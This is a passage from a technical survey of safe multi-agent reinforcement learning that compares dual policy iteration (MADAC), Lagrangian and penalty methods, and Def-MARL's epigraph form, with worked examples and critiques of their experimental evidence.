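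### Tolerating a small risk

Designers could also let the team pursue reward wherever the estimated risk is below a threshold, as Thananjeyan and colleagues do. But the estimate can be misleadingly low because the safety critic discounts later violations. In their maze task, the discount factor was 0.5 and the threshold 0.15, so a certain collision three steps ahead counts as 0.5³ = 0.125, which is below the threshold. A higher discount factor gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far makes safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart.

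Small risks also accumulate. A 1 percent risk per trip becomes a 63 percent risk over 100 independent trips. That may be acceptable for breaking a speed limit, and many methods limit or penalize violations instead of separating states. To do the same for collisions, the team would need reliable risk estimates in the states where its search for a safe policy has failed.

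## Learning the task and the safe set together

Inside the identified safe set, the agents pursue reward but must keep the next state in the set. Whether one agent's action does this depends on what the others do at the same time, so no agent can list its safe actions in advance. An agent that takes a very rewarding action may also leave a teammate with no safe action.

Suppose two goods lifts share a power supply. Each can draw a whole number of units from 0 to 5, and the breaker trips if they draw more than 4 in total. To be safe, the lifts must never trip the breaker. At each step the team earns 1 for every unit lift 1 draws and 3 for every unit lift 2 draws, so the best safe choice gives all 4 units to lift 2 and earns 12.

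If both lifts start at 0 and update simultaneously, each has 4 free units available and draws them all, so the breaker trips. If lift 1 exceeded the limit by drawing 5 units, no action by lift 2 would be safe.

### Invariant action sets

Let Vₕ be the safety value function of the current joint safety policy. Li and Azizan define the team's *invariant action set* in state x as

U(x) = { u : Vₕ(f(x, u)) ≥ 0 }.

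It contains a joint action if the safety policy could take over in the next state and avoid all violations from there. For a single agent i, the set depends on the other agents' actions u₋ᵢ:

Uᵢ(x, u₋ᵢ) = { uᵢ : (uᵢ, u₋ᵢ) is in U(x) }.

The definition applies only if agent i has at least one such action. For the lifts, U(x) contains 15 of the 36 joint actions. If lift 2 draws 3 units, lift 1 can draw 0 or 1, but if lift 2 draws 5, lift 1 has no safe action.

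A fixed limit of 2 units per lift would remove this dependence, because each lift could then choose its draw independently of the other's. But only 9 of the 15 safe joint actions would remain, and the best reward would fall from 12 to 8.

The invariant action set is also larger when the safety policy can keep the team safe starting from more states. It excludes any action that leads to an uncertified state, even if another joint policy could continue safely from there.

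### Multi-agent dual policy iteration

Li and Azizan's algorithm gives each agent a safety policy and a task policy. At the start the two are identical and the identified safe set is empty. Each round then has six steps:

1. Run the one-agent-at-a-time safety search for a few rounds, and compute Vₕ for the resulting safety policy.
2. In every state outside the previous round's identified safe set, copy the new safety policy into the task policy.
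3. Compute the reward value function V^π of the task policy.
4. Recompute the identified safe set, which now consists of all states with Vₕ(x) ≥ 0.
5. Put the agents in a random order. In every state of the new set, each agent in turn switches to the action in its invariant action set that maximises r(x, u) + γV^π(f(x, u)), given the latest actions of the others.
6. In every state outside the new set, copy the safety policy into the task policy.

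Step 2 matters in states that have just entered the set, although it may look redundant after step 6 of the previous round. There the task policy still contains the actions of the old safety policy, which failed from those states. After step 2, the agents begin step 5 from a joint action that keeps them in the set.

Step 5 takes no more comparisons per state than one round of the safety search.

### Why a safe action always remains

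When the agents first reach step 5 with a non-empty set, the task policy equals the safety policy everywhere. The current joint action therefore keeps the team in the set, so the first agent's current action is permitted. Any action it chooses from its invariant action set gives a new joint action that is also permitted. The second agent can then keep its current action, and the same holds for every agent after it. Simultaneous updates would break this argument, as they do for the lifts, because each agent would rely on actions that its teammates were about to change.

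The safety policy has changed by later rounds, but the task policy's joint action is still permitted in any state that was already in the set. The action leads to a next state whose value was at least 0 under the old safety policy, and safety values never fall during the search, so that value is still at least 0. In newly certified states, step 2 provides a permitted joint action. Li and Azizan conclude by induction that no agent ever faces an empty set in step 5.

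The safety search doesn't depend on the task policy, so learning the task can't shrink the identified safe set. After every round, the task policy is safe from the same states as the safety policy. From inside the set, it always moves to another state in the set. From outside, it follows the safety policy, which violates the constraint before the team can enter the set, because if the team could enter without a violation, the starting state would already have been in the set.

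Once a state is in the set, the expected reward from it never falls either. The old task policy never leaves the old set from such a state, so copying new actions into states outside that set doesn't change the expected reward. In step 5, each agent can keep its current action, so its turn can't lower the expected reward. The argument from the safety search then applies, with a sum of rewards in place of a minimum.

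### The equilibrium the team reaches

A joint policy is a *generalized Nash equilibrium* if it satisfies the shared constraint and no agent can improve the shared objective by changing only its own policy without violating that constraint. Here, the constraint is that the joint action in each state x of the identified safe set must belong to U(x). Li and Azizan prove that their algorithm converges to such an equilibrium for the two-fold objective, which counts reward inside the set and the safety value outside it.

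Once the algorithm converges, each agent's action inside the safe set is its best permitted response to the others. Outside the set, the task policy copies a safety policy that no agent can improve alone. An agent also can't do better by changing its actions in both regions at once, because the safety value from a starting state outside the set doesn't depend on actions inside it.

An agent can't safely earn more by leaving the identified safe set on its own to pass through a safe but uncertified state, because doing so always causes a violation. Outside the set, its teammates follow the converged safety policy. If the agent's own actions there could keep the team safe, it could have improved the safety policy by itself, and the safety search would not have stopped. Li and Azizan don't state this, but it follows from their proof. Leaving the set safely therefore requires at least two agents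 to change their policies together.

The equilibrium can still be poor. Suppose the lifts start at 0 and lift 1 updates first. It takes all 4 units, so lift 2 is only permitted to draw 0, and the team earns 4 per step instead of 12. Later rounds change nothing, whatever the order, because lift 2 can't draw more and lift 1 would reduce the reward by drawing less. If lift 2 updates first, the team earns 12. Every way of dividing the 4 units is a generalized Nash equilibrium, with rewards of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12.

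The plank robots got stuck because the effect of one robot's turn depended on the other's. The lifts' rewards add together, so their poor equilibria come only from the shared limit. Without the breaker, the only equilibrium would be for both lifts to draw 5 units.

A team can therefore lose reward twice, once because the safety search finds too small a set and again because the task search stops at a poor policy inside it. The single-agent predecessor by Li and colleagues, which handles worst-case disturbances, avoids both losses. They prove that their dual policy iteration reaches the maximal safe set and the best task policy within it.

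Li and Azizan describe their algorithm as the first with guaranteed convergence to a generalized Nash equilibrium in cooperative games where the constraint applies in every state. In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023), Alatur, He and colleagues had already proved convergence to an approximate equilibrium of this kind for limits on average cost. In each round of their method, every agent computes its best response within the limits, but only the agent with the largest gain switches. The method also covers some teams whose members have different objectives, but it has to start from a joint policy that already satisfies the limits. Dual policy iteration can start from any joint policy, because the safety search looks for a safe one.

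### Computing the safe set first

Step 1 can include any number of rounds of the safety search. With enough rounds, the search finishes before the agents pursue any reward, and the identified safe set stays fixed from then on. This works in small problems, where the algorithm can store a value for every state in a table and update all of them. Li and Azizan expect it to work poorly in deep learning, and Li and colleagues warn of the same problem for a single agent.

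A neural network is reliable only near the states in its training data. Suppose HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, first learns only to be safe. Nothing rewards it for running, so most of its data may come from standing still or moving slowly. When a task policy then learns to run close to the speed limit, it enters states where the safety network has to extrapolate. Training also steers the task policy toward states that the network wrongly certifies. If the safety and task policies learn together, the safety network can train on the states the task policy visits. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper reports an experiment that compares learning safety first with learning both together.

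Single-agent work suggests that learning safety first can succeed if the safety check is reliable wherever the task policy goes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect safety filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the maximal safe set. If every training run starts inside that set, the agent never leaves it during training. The paper proves that an optimal policy for the filtered environment then earns as much, with the filter in place, as the best safe policy. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, the filtered agents had no safety violations during training, and their final reward matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

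Yun and colleagues also train for safety first, but their filter relies on simulations of a backup policy rather than a network's safety estimate. Their theorem guarantees the best reward only among the policies that the backup policy can certify. The task policy also has to learn with the filter in place. When they added the filter only after training, the quadrotor was still safe in every episode, but its tracking errors were 41 to 45 percent larger.

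To use this approach, a team would need a filter for joint actions. If the safety policy came from the one-agent-at-a-time search, the filter would still block safe joint actions that lead out of the identified safe set.

### From tables to neural networks

For large problems, Li and Azizan propose *multi-agent dual actor-critic* (MADAC), which replaces the tables with neural networks. Each agent has one network for its task policy and one for its safety policy. The team shares four *critics*, networks that estimate the value of a joint action in a given state. Two task critics estimate future reward, and two safety critics estimate Vₕ in the next state. MADAC uses the lower estimate from each pair, so a joint action counts as permitted if both safety estimates are at least 0.

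The task policies act in the simulator, and MADAC stores what happens. Each training step draws a sample of stored transitions and slightly adjusts every network:

- The safety critics move toward γ · min{ h(x′), Qₕ(x′, πₕ(x′)) }, where x′ is the next state, Qₕ is the lower safety estimate and πₕ is the joint safety policy. This is the recursion for Vₕ, applied one step later.
- The agents adjust their safety policies in turn to raise the safety estimate.
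- In sampled states outside the identified safe set, each task policy moves toward the action of the agent's safety policy. The loss is the squared distance between the two actions, so imitation takes the place of copying.
- The task critics learn from the rewards, plus a bonus for varied actions that encourages exploration.
- In sampled states inside the set, the agents adjust their task policies in turn to raise the reward estimate, the same bonus and λᵢ times the safety estimate.

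λᵢ is a *Lagrange multiplier* that sets how heavily unsafe actions are penalized. Agents with continuous actions can't enumerate their invariant action sets, so MADAC uses this penalty instead of a strict restriction. Each agent has one multiplier, which rises while the average safety estimate over the sampled states in the set is negative and falls toward 0 while the average is positive.

This average is weaker than a condition that applies in every state, and the difference matters because learned values contain errors. In Li and Azizan's form every safe state has the value 0, so with exact values a single unsafe action would make the average negative. But if the estimate is +0.01 in 99 states and −0.5 in the hundredth, the average is about +0.005, and the multiplier falls although one action leads out of the set. The multiplier may also keep rising when every action is safe, because the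 lower of two noisy estimates of 0 tends to be negative.

The single-agent algorithm by Li and colleagues instead uses a network that gives each state its own multiplier. Outside the identified safe set, they train the network to push the multiplier toward a fixed maximum, so that safety outweighs reward. MADAC needs no such maximum because the imitation loss leaves reward out of the objective in those states.

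Multipliers can also fail in teams in a way they don't with a single controller. In an example by Alatur and colleagues, two agents each choose action 1 or 2. The team gets a reward of 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if they differ. Choosing 2 together has a cost of 1, and the average cost must not exceed 0.5. The standard method sets the multiplier to 1, which reduces the net reward for choosing 2 together from 4 to 3. Choosing 2 together then looks as good as choosing 1 together, although it has twice the permitted cost.

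A single controller could flip a coin between the two matching choices and earn 3.5 on average, at a cost of exactly 0.5. Agents that randomise independently can earn at most about 3.09 within the limit. The example shows that the standard justification for multipliers with one controller doesn't extend to teams. It doesn't show that MADAC fails in this way, because the example concerns average cost and MADAC's multipliers keep changing during training.

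Li and Azizan acknowledge that MADAC doesn't, in general, inherit the strict convergence guarantees of the tabular algorithm. The proof that a safe action always remains requires a current joint action that is certain to keep the team in the set, but MADAC can only estimate whether an action will do so. Imitation also reproduces the safety policy only approximately. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) proves that a single-agent policy restricted to the exact set of feasible actions never leaves the feasible region, but it similarly acknowledges that its learned version only approximates this restriction and doesn't guarantee safety.

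Yun and colleagues list MADAC among the methods whose learned policies generally have no formal guarantee. They say that the learned safety values may be wrong, and that even with correct values, constrained training doesn't ensure that the policy network's actions satisfy the constraint. MADAC has no safety filter to correct actions that violate the constraint during operation.

### Experiments with three simulated robots

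Li and Azizan tested MADAC on three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In each task, the robot earns reward mainly for moving forward quickly. Each agent controls the torques in one group of the robot's joints. The tests used two different groupings for each robot, which gave six tasks.

| Robot | Agents and joints | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, two legs | 2 agents with 3 joints each, or 3 with 2 | Torso angle from −0.3 to 0.3; speed at most 2.5 |
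| Walker2D, two legs | 2 agents with 3 joints each, or 3 with 2 | Torso height from 1.0 to 1.8; speed at most 1.5 |
| Ant, four legs | 2 agents with 4 joints each, or 4 with 2 | Torso height from 0.2 to 1.0; cosine of the tilt angle at least −0.7; no collision with zigzag walls |

They compared MADAC with four other methods. HAPPO and HASAC maximize reward without constraints. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, both from earlier work on safe multi-robot control, are designed to keep costs within a limit as well. They trained each method five times per task, with different random seeds. Episodes continued after a violation so that early endings couldn't raise or lower a method's reward. They made an exception for MACPO on Ant, which failed to learn under this rule.

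Li and Azizan report the results as training curves of reward and constraint violation per episode. HAPPO and HASAC violated the constraints heavily in all six tasks. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian throughout. MAPPO-Lagrangian had about as few violations as MADAC on HalfCheetah, but more on Walker2D and Ant. MACPO did worst of the three and struggled to learn a policy without violations even on HalfCheetah.

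On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, the unconstrained methods earned more reward than MADAC. On Ant, MADAC earned about as much as HASAC and far more than HAPPO, with far fewer violations than either. Li and Azizan see this as evidence for their dual policy iteration. But the results may differ between robots largely because their safety limits differ. HalfCheetah and Walker2D are rewarded for speed but have a speed limit, so any safe policy has to give up reward. Ant has no speed limit, so it can run fast while staying upright and avoiding the walls.

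### How strong the evidence is

MADAC differs from the other safe methods in how it learns from data as well as in how it handles safety, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. MADAC builds on HASAC, which is *off-policy*, meaning that it can reuse data collected by earlier versions of the policy. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian are *on-policy*, so they need fresh data for each update. Li and Azizan plot the results against the number of samples, which may favor MADAC because off-policy methods often learn more from the same number.

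*Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced HASAC and reports that it performed best in 31 of 35 tasks and learned faster than existing methods. The paper also found that HASAC's varied actions help agents escape poor equilibria. On Ant, MADAC's reward was close to HASAC's and far above that of the on-policy HAPPO, so HASAC must also have earned far more than HAPPO. Neither HASAC nor HAPPO has a safety mechanism, so at least part of MADAC's lead in reward probably comes from the underlying learner.

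A fairer test would add a simple cost multiplier to HASAC and compare the result with MADAC. Li and colleagues made such a comparison for a single agent, building every method on the same off-policy learner. Without disturbances, a plain multiplier method was also safe in all three of their tasks, but their own method earned more reward. This supports the idea that the dual design increases reward, although their method also trained against adversaries, which may have contributed. It also suggests that MADAC's rivals may have committed more violations partly because they used on-policy learners.

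Li and Azizan don't test MADAC's components separately either. They don't remove the imitation loss or train the safety critics in advance, so it is unclear which parts of the method produce the results.

The tasks are also a limited test of teamwork. They have at most four agents, which are parts of one body and all see the full state. A single policy network could control all six or eight joints, as in the Walker2D experiments by Li and colleagues. Li and Azizan don't compare their method with such a controller, so they don't show how much reward or safety the team loses by updating one agent at a time. They also don't test teams of ten or twenty agents, where comparing joint actions becomes impractical and their method should help most.

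No experiment isolates the safe but uncertified states. Total violations per episode don't show whether the team started in a doomed state, failed to find a safe joint policy that existed, or left the identified safe set because a critic was wrong. Researchers could separate these cases in a problem small enough to compute the maximal safe set exactly, such as two cars on a short road. They could run the tabular algorithm from many starting policies, measure how much of the maximal safe set it finds, and then start the team in the states it missed. From those states, they could count how often the safety policy avoids a violation and how often a policy that keeps pursuing reward does.

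## Limiting or pricing violations instead of separating states

Dual policy iteration must sort the states before it can determine what the agents should optimise in each one. Many other methods use a single objective in every state and either penalise violations or set a limit on them, so they need neither a separate safety policy nor an identified safe set.

### A price for each violation

The simplest objective of this kind subtracts a penalty from the reward, for example r(x, u) − β · max{0, −h(x)}, where β is the penalty per unit of violation. Any reinforcement learning method can maximise it, and it applies in every state. In a doomed state, the team weighs the reward it can still earn against the violation it can still avoid. For a speed limit, this is arguably what a designer wants. Because the penalties add up over time, the team also has a reason to return to safety after its worst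 violation.

β is hard to choose. Suppose the two lifts from the earlier example lose β in reward for each unit they draw above the limit of 4. At β = 2, the best joint choice gives 5 units to lift 2 and none to lift 1. Its reward is 15 − 2 = 13, compared with 12 for the best safe choice. The lifts respect the limit only if β exceeds 3, the reward for one more unit on lift 2. In a longer task, the threshold depends on everything the team could gain later from one violation, which is hard to know in advance.

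Setting β very high can make learning fail. In *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, So and Fan (2023) trained single-agent controllers with different penalty weights. For a simple object moving along a line, a weight of 10 kept the controller safe from every tested start, at a cost within about 1 percent of their own method's. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, the share of safe runs was 0 without a penalty, 67.6 percent with a weight of 1 and 3.7 percent with a weight of 10. They suspect that the large penalties destabilised training.

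### A limit on expected cost

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extended limits on average cost to teams of learning agents. It introduced two methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which also appear in a 2023 journal article on multi-robot control. Each agent has its own costs, and the expected discounted total of each cost must stay below a limit. An agent's cost at each step depends on the state and its own action, so the other agents affect it only through later states. The lifts don't fit this form directly, because the breaker trips when both draw too much at the same moment. A designer would have to record the trip in the next state and assign the cost there.

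MACPO updates the agents one at a time in random order. Each agent looks for a policy that raises the team's expected reward, given the new policies of the agents before it, while its estimated costs stay within their limits. It may move only a small distance from its current policy, because the cost estimate assumes that the team keeps visiting the same states as before. Gu and colleagues prove that the true cost exceeds the estimate by at most ν times the sum of all the agents' distances, with

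ν = 4γ · A / (1 − γ)²,

where A is the largest amount by which a single action can change the expected total cost. If every agent leaves room for this error, the team's reward never falls and every cost limit holds after every update.

The theorem applies only if the starting policy already meets the limits. The permitted distance depends on how far the current cost is below its limit, so with a limit of 10 and a current cost of 12, the distance is negative and no update qualifies. The steps can also be extremely small. At γ = 0.99, ν is 39,600 · A, so if the current cost is A below its limit and the estimated cost stays the same, the distances can add up to only about 0.000025.

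The practical version of MACPO drops the error term and limits the average distance over the visited states instead of the largest distance. If an update still breaks a limit, the agent takes a recovery step that lowers its cost and ignores reward. This resembles the priority in the two-fold objective, but it applies to an agent's whole policy rather than to particular states. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that these updates don't guarantee that every trajectory satisfies the constraint, because of sampling errors and approximations.

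Exact updates wouldn't guarantee this either, because the theorem only limits an average, taken over starting states as well as over random outcomes.

MAPPO-Lagrangian subtracts the cost, multiplied by λ, from the objective. λ rises while the cost exceeds its limit and falls while the cost is below it. According to the 2022 review by Gu and colleagues, the method is easy to implement and needs less computing time than MACPO on most of the challenging tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that hard constraints are satisfied.

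The original experiments used simulated MuJoCo robots and a two-armed robot inserting a peg into a hole. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both reduced costs to zero or almost zero, even from unsafe initial policies, while three methods that didn't account for the constraints kept violating them. MACPO's costs fell more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. These results are better than those in Li and Azizan's tests, where MACPO had difficulty avoiding violations, but the tasks and constraints differed.

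Limits on expected cost have a clear advantage when the dynamics are random. If a gust of wind can push a drone into a wall from any state, however rarely, Li and Azizan's identified safe set is empty, but the expected cost is still lower for a careful team than for a careless one.

### Why the multiplier only rises

The multiplier causes trouble when the limit is zero. Let J be the total cost of the task, such as time or energy, which the team wants to keep low. The Lagrangian method looks for the joint policy that minimises

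J + λ · Σₜ max{0, −h(xₜ)}

and adjusts λ by gradient ascent. The slope of this expression with respect to λ is the sum of the violations. With a positive limit d, the slope would be that sum minus d, which is negative once violations are rare enough. With a limit of zero it is never negative, so λ never falls. Violations are common early in training, and λ keeps whatever value they have pushed it to.

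The slope with respect to the policy contains λ as a factor. Suppose the learning rate for λ is 0.003 and unavoidable violations contribute 0.5 to the slope with respect to λ at each update. After 100,000 updates, λ has risen by 150, and a unit of violation affects the policy at least 150 times as strongly as a unit of task cost. One remedy is to divide the whole expression by 1 + λ, but this reduces the task's weight to less than 1 percent. According to So and Fan, if no policy can keep some of the states safe, λ grows until training becomes unstable or λ reaches a preset maximum.

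Because the same λ applies in every state, doomed states can interfere with what the team learns in safe ones. This is a practical argument for separating states, as MADAC does. Its multipliers would be just as one-sided with exact values, since Li and Azizan's safety value never exceeds 0, but MADAC updates them only with states from the identified safe set, so doomed states don't push them up.

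Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, tested the problem in teams of agents. They found that the official code for MAPPO-Lagrangian uses a learning rate of only 10⁻⁷ for λ, so λ barely changes and the method behaves like a fixed penalty. Starting λ at 1 generally gave low task costs but frequent violations, while starting it at 5 gave safer behaviour but high task costs. When they raised the learning rate to 0.003, training became unstable.

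They also tried replacing the sum of violations with the worst value of h on the trajectory. This value can be on the safe side of the limit, so λ could fall, but λ still rose throughout training. This suggests that the one-sided slope does not fully explain the rise.

### A budget instead of a price

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, Def-MARL, replaces the price with a budget. It uses the *epigraph form*, a standard way of rewriting optimisation problems that So and Fan had applied to a single agent. Let W be the worst violation on the trajectory, meaning the largest value of −h(xₜ). W is negative if the team always keeps some margin. The problem then has two parts:

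1. For a given budget z, find the joint policy that minimises max{W, J − z}.
2. Find the smallest z for which this minimum is at most 0.

If the larger of the two terms is at most 0, both are, so the team stays safe and its cost is within the budget. The smallest workable budget is therefore the lowest cost at which the team can stay safe.

Suppose two robots can squeeze through a narrow aisle together, take a detour, or wait until the aisle is empty. The table shows max{W, J − z} for three budgets.

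| Option | Task cost J | Worst violation W | z = 40 | z = 60 | z = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Detour | 60 | −0.5 | 20 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wait | 100 | −2 | 60 | 40 | −2 |

With a budget of 40, the robots choose the aisle and collide. A value of 1 means that no option is both safe and within the budget. With a budget of 60, the smallest that works, they take the detour. With a budget of 200, they wait, although the detour is also safe, because with a budget that large they can improve only the margin.

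Since z is subtracted and doesn't multiply anything, raising it never magnifies the slope with respect to the policy. The objective also has a recursion. If a step has a task cost of l, the remaining budget is z − l, and the value satisfies

V(x, z) = max{ −h(x), V(x′, z − l) }.

The learner trains one policy for all budgets by giving it z as an additional input and starting each run with a random z.

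So and Fan show the effect of z on a simulated F16 fighter jet that has to descend to a low altitude and stay there without leaving a flight corridor. A violation may have been unavoidable from some of the random starting states.

| Method | Runs without a violation | Runs that reached and held the altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, z = 0 | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Fixed budget, z = 1.8 | 85.6% | 2.2% |
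| Smallest workable budget | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| Lagrangian method | 82.7% | 1.2% |

### Finding the budget from local information

A team can't easily compute its smallest workable budget while it operates, because no agent sees the whole state. Def-MARL therefore splits W into one worst violation Wᵢ for each agent. Agent i estimates Wᵢ from its own observations and messages from its neighbours, and searches for the smallest budget zᵢ at which the estimate is at most 0. This search is fast because zᵢ is a single number. The agents then exchange their results and all use the largest zᵢ. Only the centralised training uses an estimate of the team's total task cost.

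Zhang and colleagues prove that the largest zᵢ equals the team's smallest workable budget, provided that no two budgets lead to the same cost. The proof seems to have a gap. It first shows that raising the budget above the smallest workable one never makes the team's worst violation worse, but then applies this result to each agent separately. If robot 1 is safe at a budget of 30 but robot 2 needs 60, both use 60, which could make robot 1 unsafe by pushing it toward a wall to make room for robot 2. The agents repeat the search at every step, so robot 1 might notice the danger in time, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

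In the simulations, the agents usually skipped the exchange and each used its own zᵢ. With three agents, this made little difference to safety or cost.

### When no budget works

In a doomed state, W is positive under every joint policy, so no budget z brings max{W, J − z} down to 0. The team still uses some z, and its behaviour depends on that value. If z is at least as large as J for every policy, J − z is never positive and the maximum is always W. The team then minimises its worst violation and ignores the task. This puts safety before reward, as the two-fold objective does, but without computing a safe set.

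With a small z, the opposite happens. Suppose braking hard gives W = 1 and J = 50, while driving on gives W = 2 and J = 10. With z = 100, braking has the better value (1 versus 2). With z = 5, driving on has the better value (5 versus 45).

Zhang and colleagues don't specify which budget an agent uses when none works. In training, the budget z ranges up to a deliberately high estimate of the total cost, at least in the particle tasks described below. This is the estimated cost for agents that start as far from their goals as possible, never arrive and use full power throughout. An agent that falls back on this maximum would put safety first, but the epigraph form alone doesn't ensure that the agent will do so.

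The exact objective doesn't discount W, so the team can't improve it just by postponing a violation, whereas it can under Li and Azizan's definition. Both count only the worst violation.

### Def-MARL in simulation and on drones

Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on eight simulated tasks. In six, three agents move as particles on a plane and have to reach goals, form a line or circle, or pass through a corridor without colliding. In the other two, the agents control the joints of one or two HalfCheetah robots that run behind a moving wall. They compared Def-MARL with three penalty weights and three versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian, using three training runs per method and 32 starting states.

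Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious of these methods and performed the tasks about as well as the least cautious. It used the same settings in every task, with a few exceptions such as the range of z and the length of training. In the corridor task, methods with a small penalty or multiplier left one agent behind, while under those with a large one, the agents ignored the goals.

In the six particle tasks, between 97.9 and 99.0 percent of agents stayed safe for a whole run. The share of runs with a violation can be higher than the share of unsafe agents, because a run has a violation if even one agent is unsafe. With three agents and a rate of 97.9 percent, violations occur in 2.1 percent of runs if all three agents are unsafe in each of those runs, and in 6.3 percent if only one is.

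Communication seems to become more useful as the team grows. Memory limited training to 16 agents, but a policy trained with eight also worked for 512 at the same density. Its safety rate was 99.5 percent, which still means two or three unsafe agents per run on average. When the agents exchanged their budgets, the rate rose to 99.9 percent and the task cost fell.

Part of this safety comes from a buffer. The constraint function jumps by 0.5 on each side of the boundary, and an agent accepts a budget only if its estimated Wᵢ is at most −0.4. In the line-forming task, removing the −0.4 limit lowered the safety rate from 98.6 to 93.4 percent, while tightening it to −0.5 raised the rate to 100 percent at a slightly higher task cost.

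The method also needs a reasonable upper limit for z. In the task of covering a set of goals, changing the limit by up to half had little effect. Doubling it raised the cost from 0.162 to 0.228, and cutting it to a quarter lowered the safety rate from 99.0 to 93.8 percent.

The hardware tests used small Crazyflie drones. A laptop computed the actions but gave each drone's policy only local information. The tests compared these policies with two versions of *model predictive control*, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a known model of the dynamics. In one version a central planner controlled all the drones, and in the other each drone planned for itself.

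| Test, 16 starts each | Def-MARL | Central planner | Separate planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three drones pass a corridor and cover all goals | 100% | 0% (87.5% with assigned goals) | 62.5% (with assigned goals) |
| Two drones watch a moving target: runs without a violation | 100% | 100% | 43.75% |
| The same test: time steps with the target out of sight | 85.5 | 206 | 251 |

Def-MARL also succeeded from all nine starts with seven drones in the same corridor. With 16 successes in 16 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 17 percent. The hardware tests included no other learning methods. The central planner failed mainly because its optimiser got stuck, with only the drone nearest the goals trying to reach them. The tests are therefore better evidence about coordination than about how to handle states that may be doomed.

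### A continuous-time version

*Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that act at irregular intervals. In continuous time, learning algorithms often fit the value function to a differential equation. A hard constraint makes the value jump at the edge of the safe set, and neural networks approximate such jumps badly. The epigraph form keeps the value continuous. In a test with two masses on springs, where the solution is known, the paper's method, EPI, closely matched the correct values. A version without the epigraph form was so far off that Wang and colleagues divided its values by 20 to fit them on the same plot.

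EPI also drops the random budgets. It trains one network to estimate the policy's task cost and another to estimate its worst violation, and computes z from the two. If the estimated worst violation is at most 0, the smallest workable budget is the estimated cost, and the policy keeps reducing that cost. If the estimated violation is positive, no budget works. EPI then sets z to the top of its range, a choice that Def-MARL leaves open, and the policy reduces the violation instead.

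This comes close to the two-fold objective, so EPI does sort states. But it sorts them using the task policy's own safety estimate, whereas Li and Azizan evaluate a separate safety policy. In EPI, any update to increase reward can therefore also change which states count as safe.

Wang and colleagues compared EPI with MACPO, two Lagrangian methods, a method based on control barrier functions and an adaptation of Def-MARL. EPI had the lowest or nearly the lowest cost and violation rate in every particle and MuJoCo task. MACPO's agents tended to be too cautious and retreated into corners. The adapted Def-MARL often got stuck at poor solutions, which they attribute to the random budgets.

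But the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. To adapt the rivals to continuous time, Wang and colleagues gave them only one of EPI's three training losses. In their tests, removing that loss from EPI did little harm, while removing either of the other two made EPI much worse. EPI also has no model of uncertainty. Mild noise in the dynamics hardly affected it, but stronger noise led to unstable or failed policies.

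### Safe but uncertified states without a safety search

| Method | What it needs | What the team does if it has found no safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A price for violations | Trades damage against reward |
| MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian | A limit for each cost | Treats the violation as part of the average |
| Def-MARL | An upper estimate of the task cost | Minimises the worst violation, if it falls back on a large budget |
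| Two-fold objective | A safety search and a full view of the state | Follows the safety policy and ignores reward |

Def-MARL can succeed in some states where Li and Azizan's safety search gets stuck. Suppose again that each plank robot earns a reward for turning. Under a small budget, both robots learn to turn for the reward, and they pass the post. Def-MARL estimates the worst violation under this policy, finds none and accepts the small budget. In the twin state, with a wall behind the post, the estimated violation under the small budget is 3. Under a large budget, the robots go straight, with a violation of 1. No budget avoids a violation in this state, but an agent that falls back on the largest budget incurs the smaller one.

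With accurate estimates, Def-MARL would thus distinguish two states that the safety search does not, because it also evaluates policies that pursue reward. This advantage disappears if turning earns no reward, since the reward then no longer favors turning together. Zhang and colleagues show only that training for a given budget converges to a locally optimal policy, so both robots may learn to go straight under every budget and hit the post.

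## When safety between pairs does not add up to safety for the group

The plank robots hit the post because the search for a joint policy stopped too early. For two agents with simple dynamics, a computer can calculate the maximal safe set directly, without such a search. Engineers often combine these pairwise results to judge whether a larger team is safe. This approach has the opposite weakness to Li and Azizan's, because it can certify states from which the team cannot stay safe.

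### Why engineers work with pairs

The grid method of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can handle about five state variables. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) needs all five for two air taxis at the same altitude: two for their relative position, one for relative heading and one for each taxi's speed. The calculation took less than an hour on one graphics processor. A third taxi would add four variables, making the grid 100 million times as large with 100 points per variable.

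The result for one pair applies to every pair of identical taxis, so all 120 pairs among sixteen taxis can use the same function. In their survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that reachability methods split teams into pairs to reduce computation, and warn that the resulting guarantees don't hold for the full team.

### The leaky corner

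Suppose two cars and a broken-down truck, all treated as points, are on a single-lane road and must stay at least 5 m apart. The rear car is at 0 m and travels at 30 m/s, the middle car is at 50 m and travels at 20 m/s, and the truck stands at 97 m. Both cars can brake at up to 5 m/s², so the rear car needs 90 m to stop and the middle car needs 40 m.

| Vehicles considered | Best behaviour | Smallest distance |
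|---|---|---|
| Rear car and middle car | The rear car brakes while the middle car drives on | At least 40 m |
| Middle car and truck | The middle car brakes and stops at 90 m | 7 m |
| Rear car and truck | The rear car brakes and stops at 90 m | 7 m |
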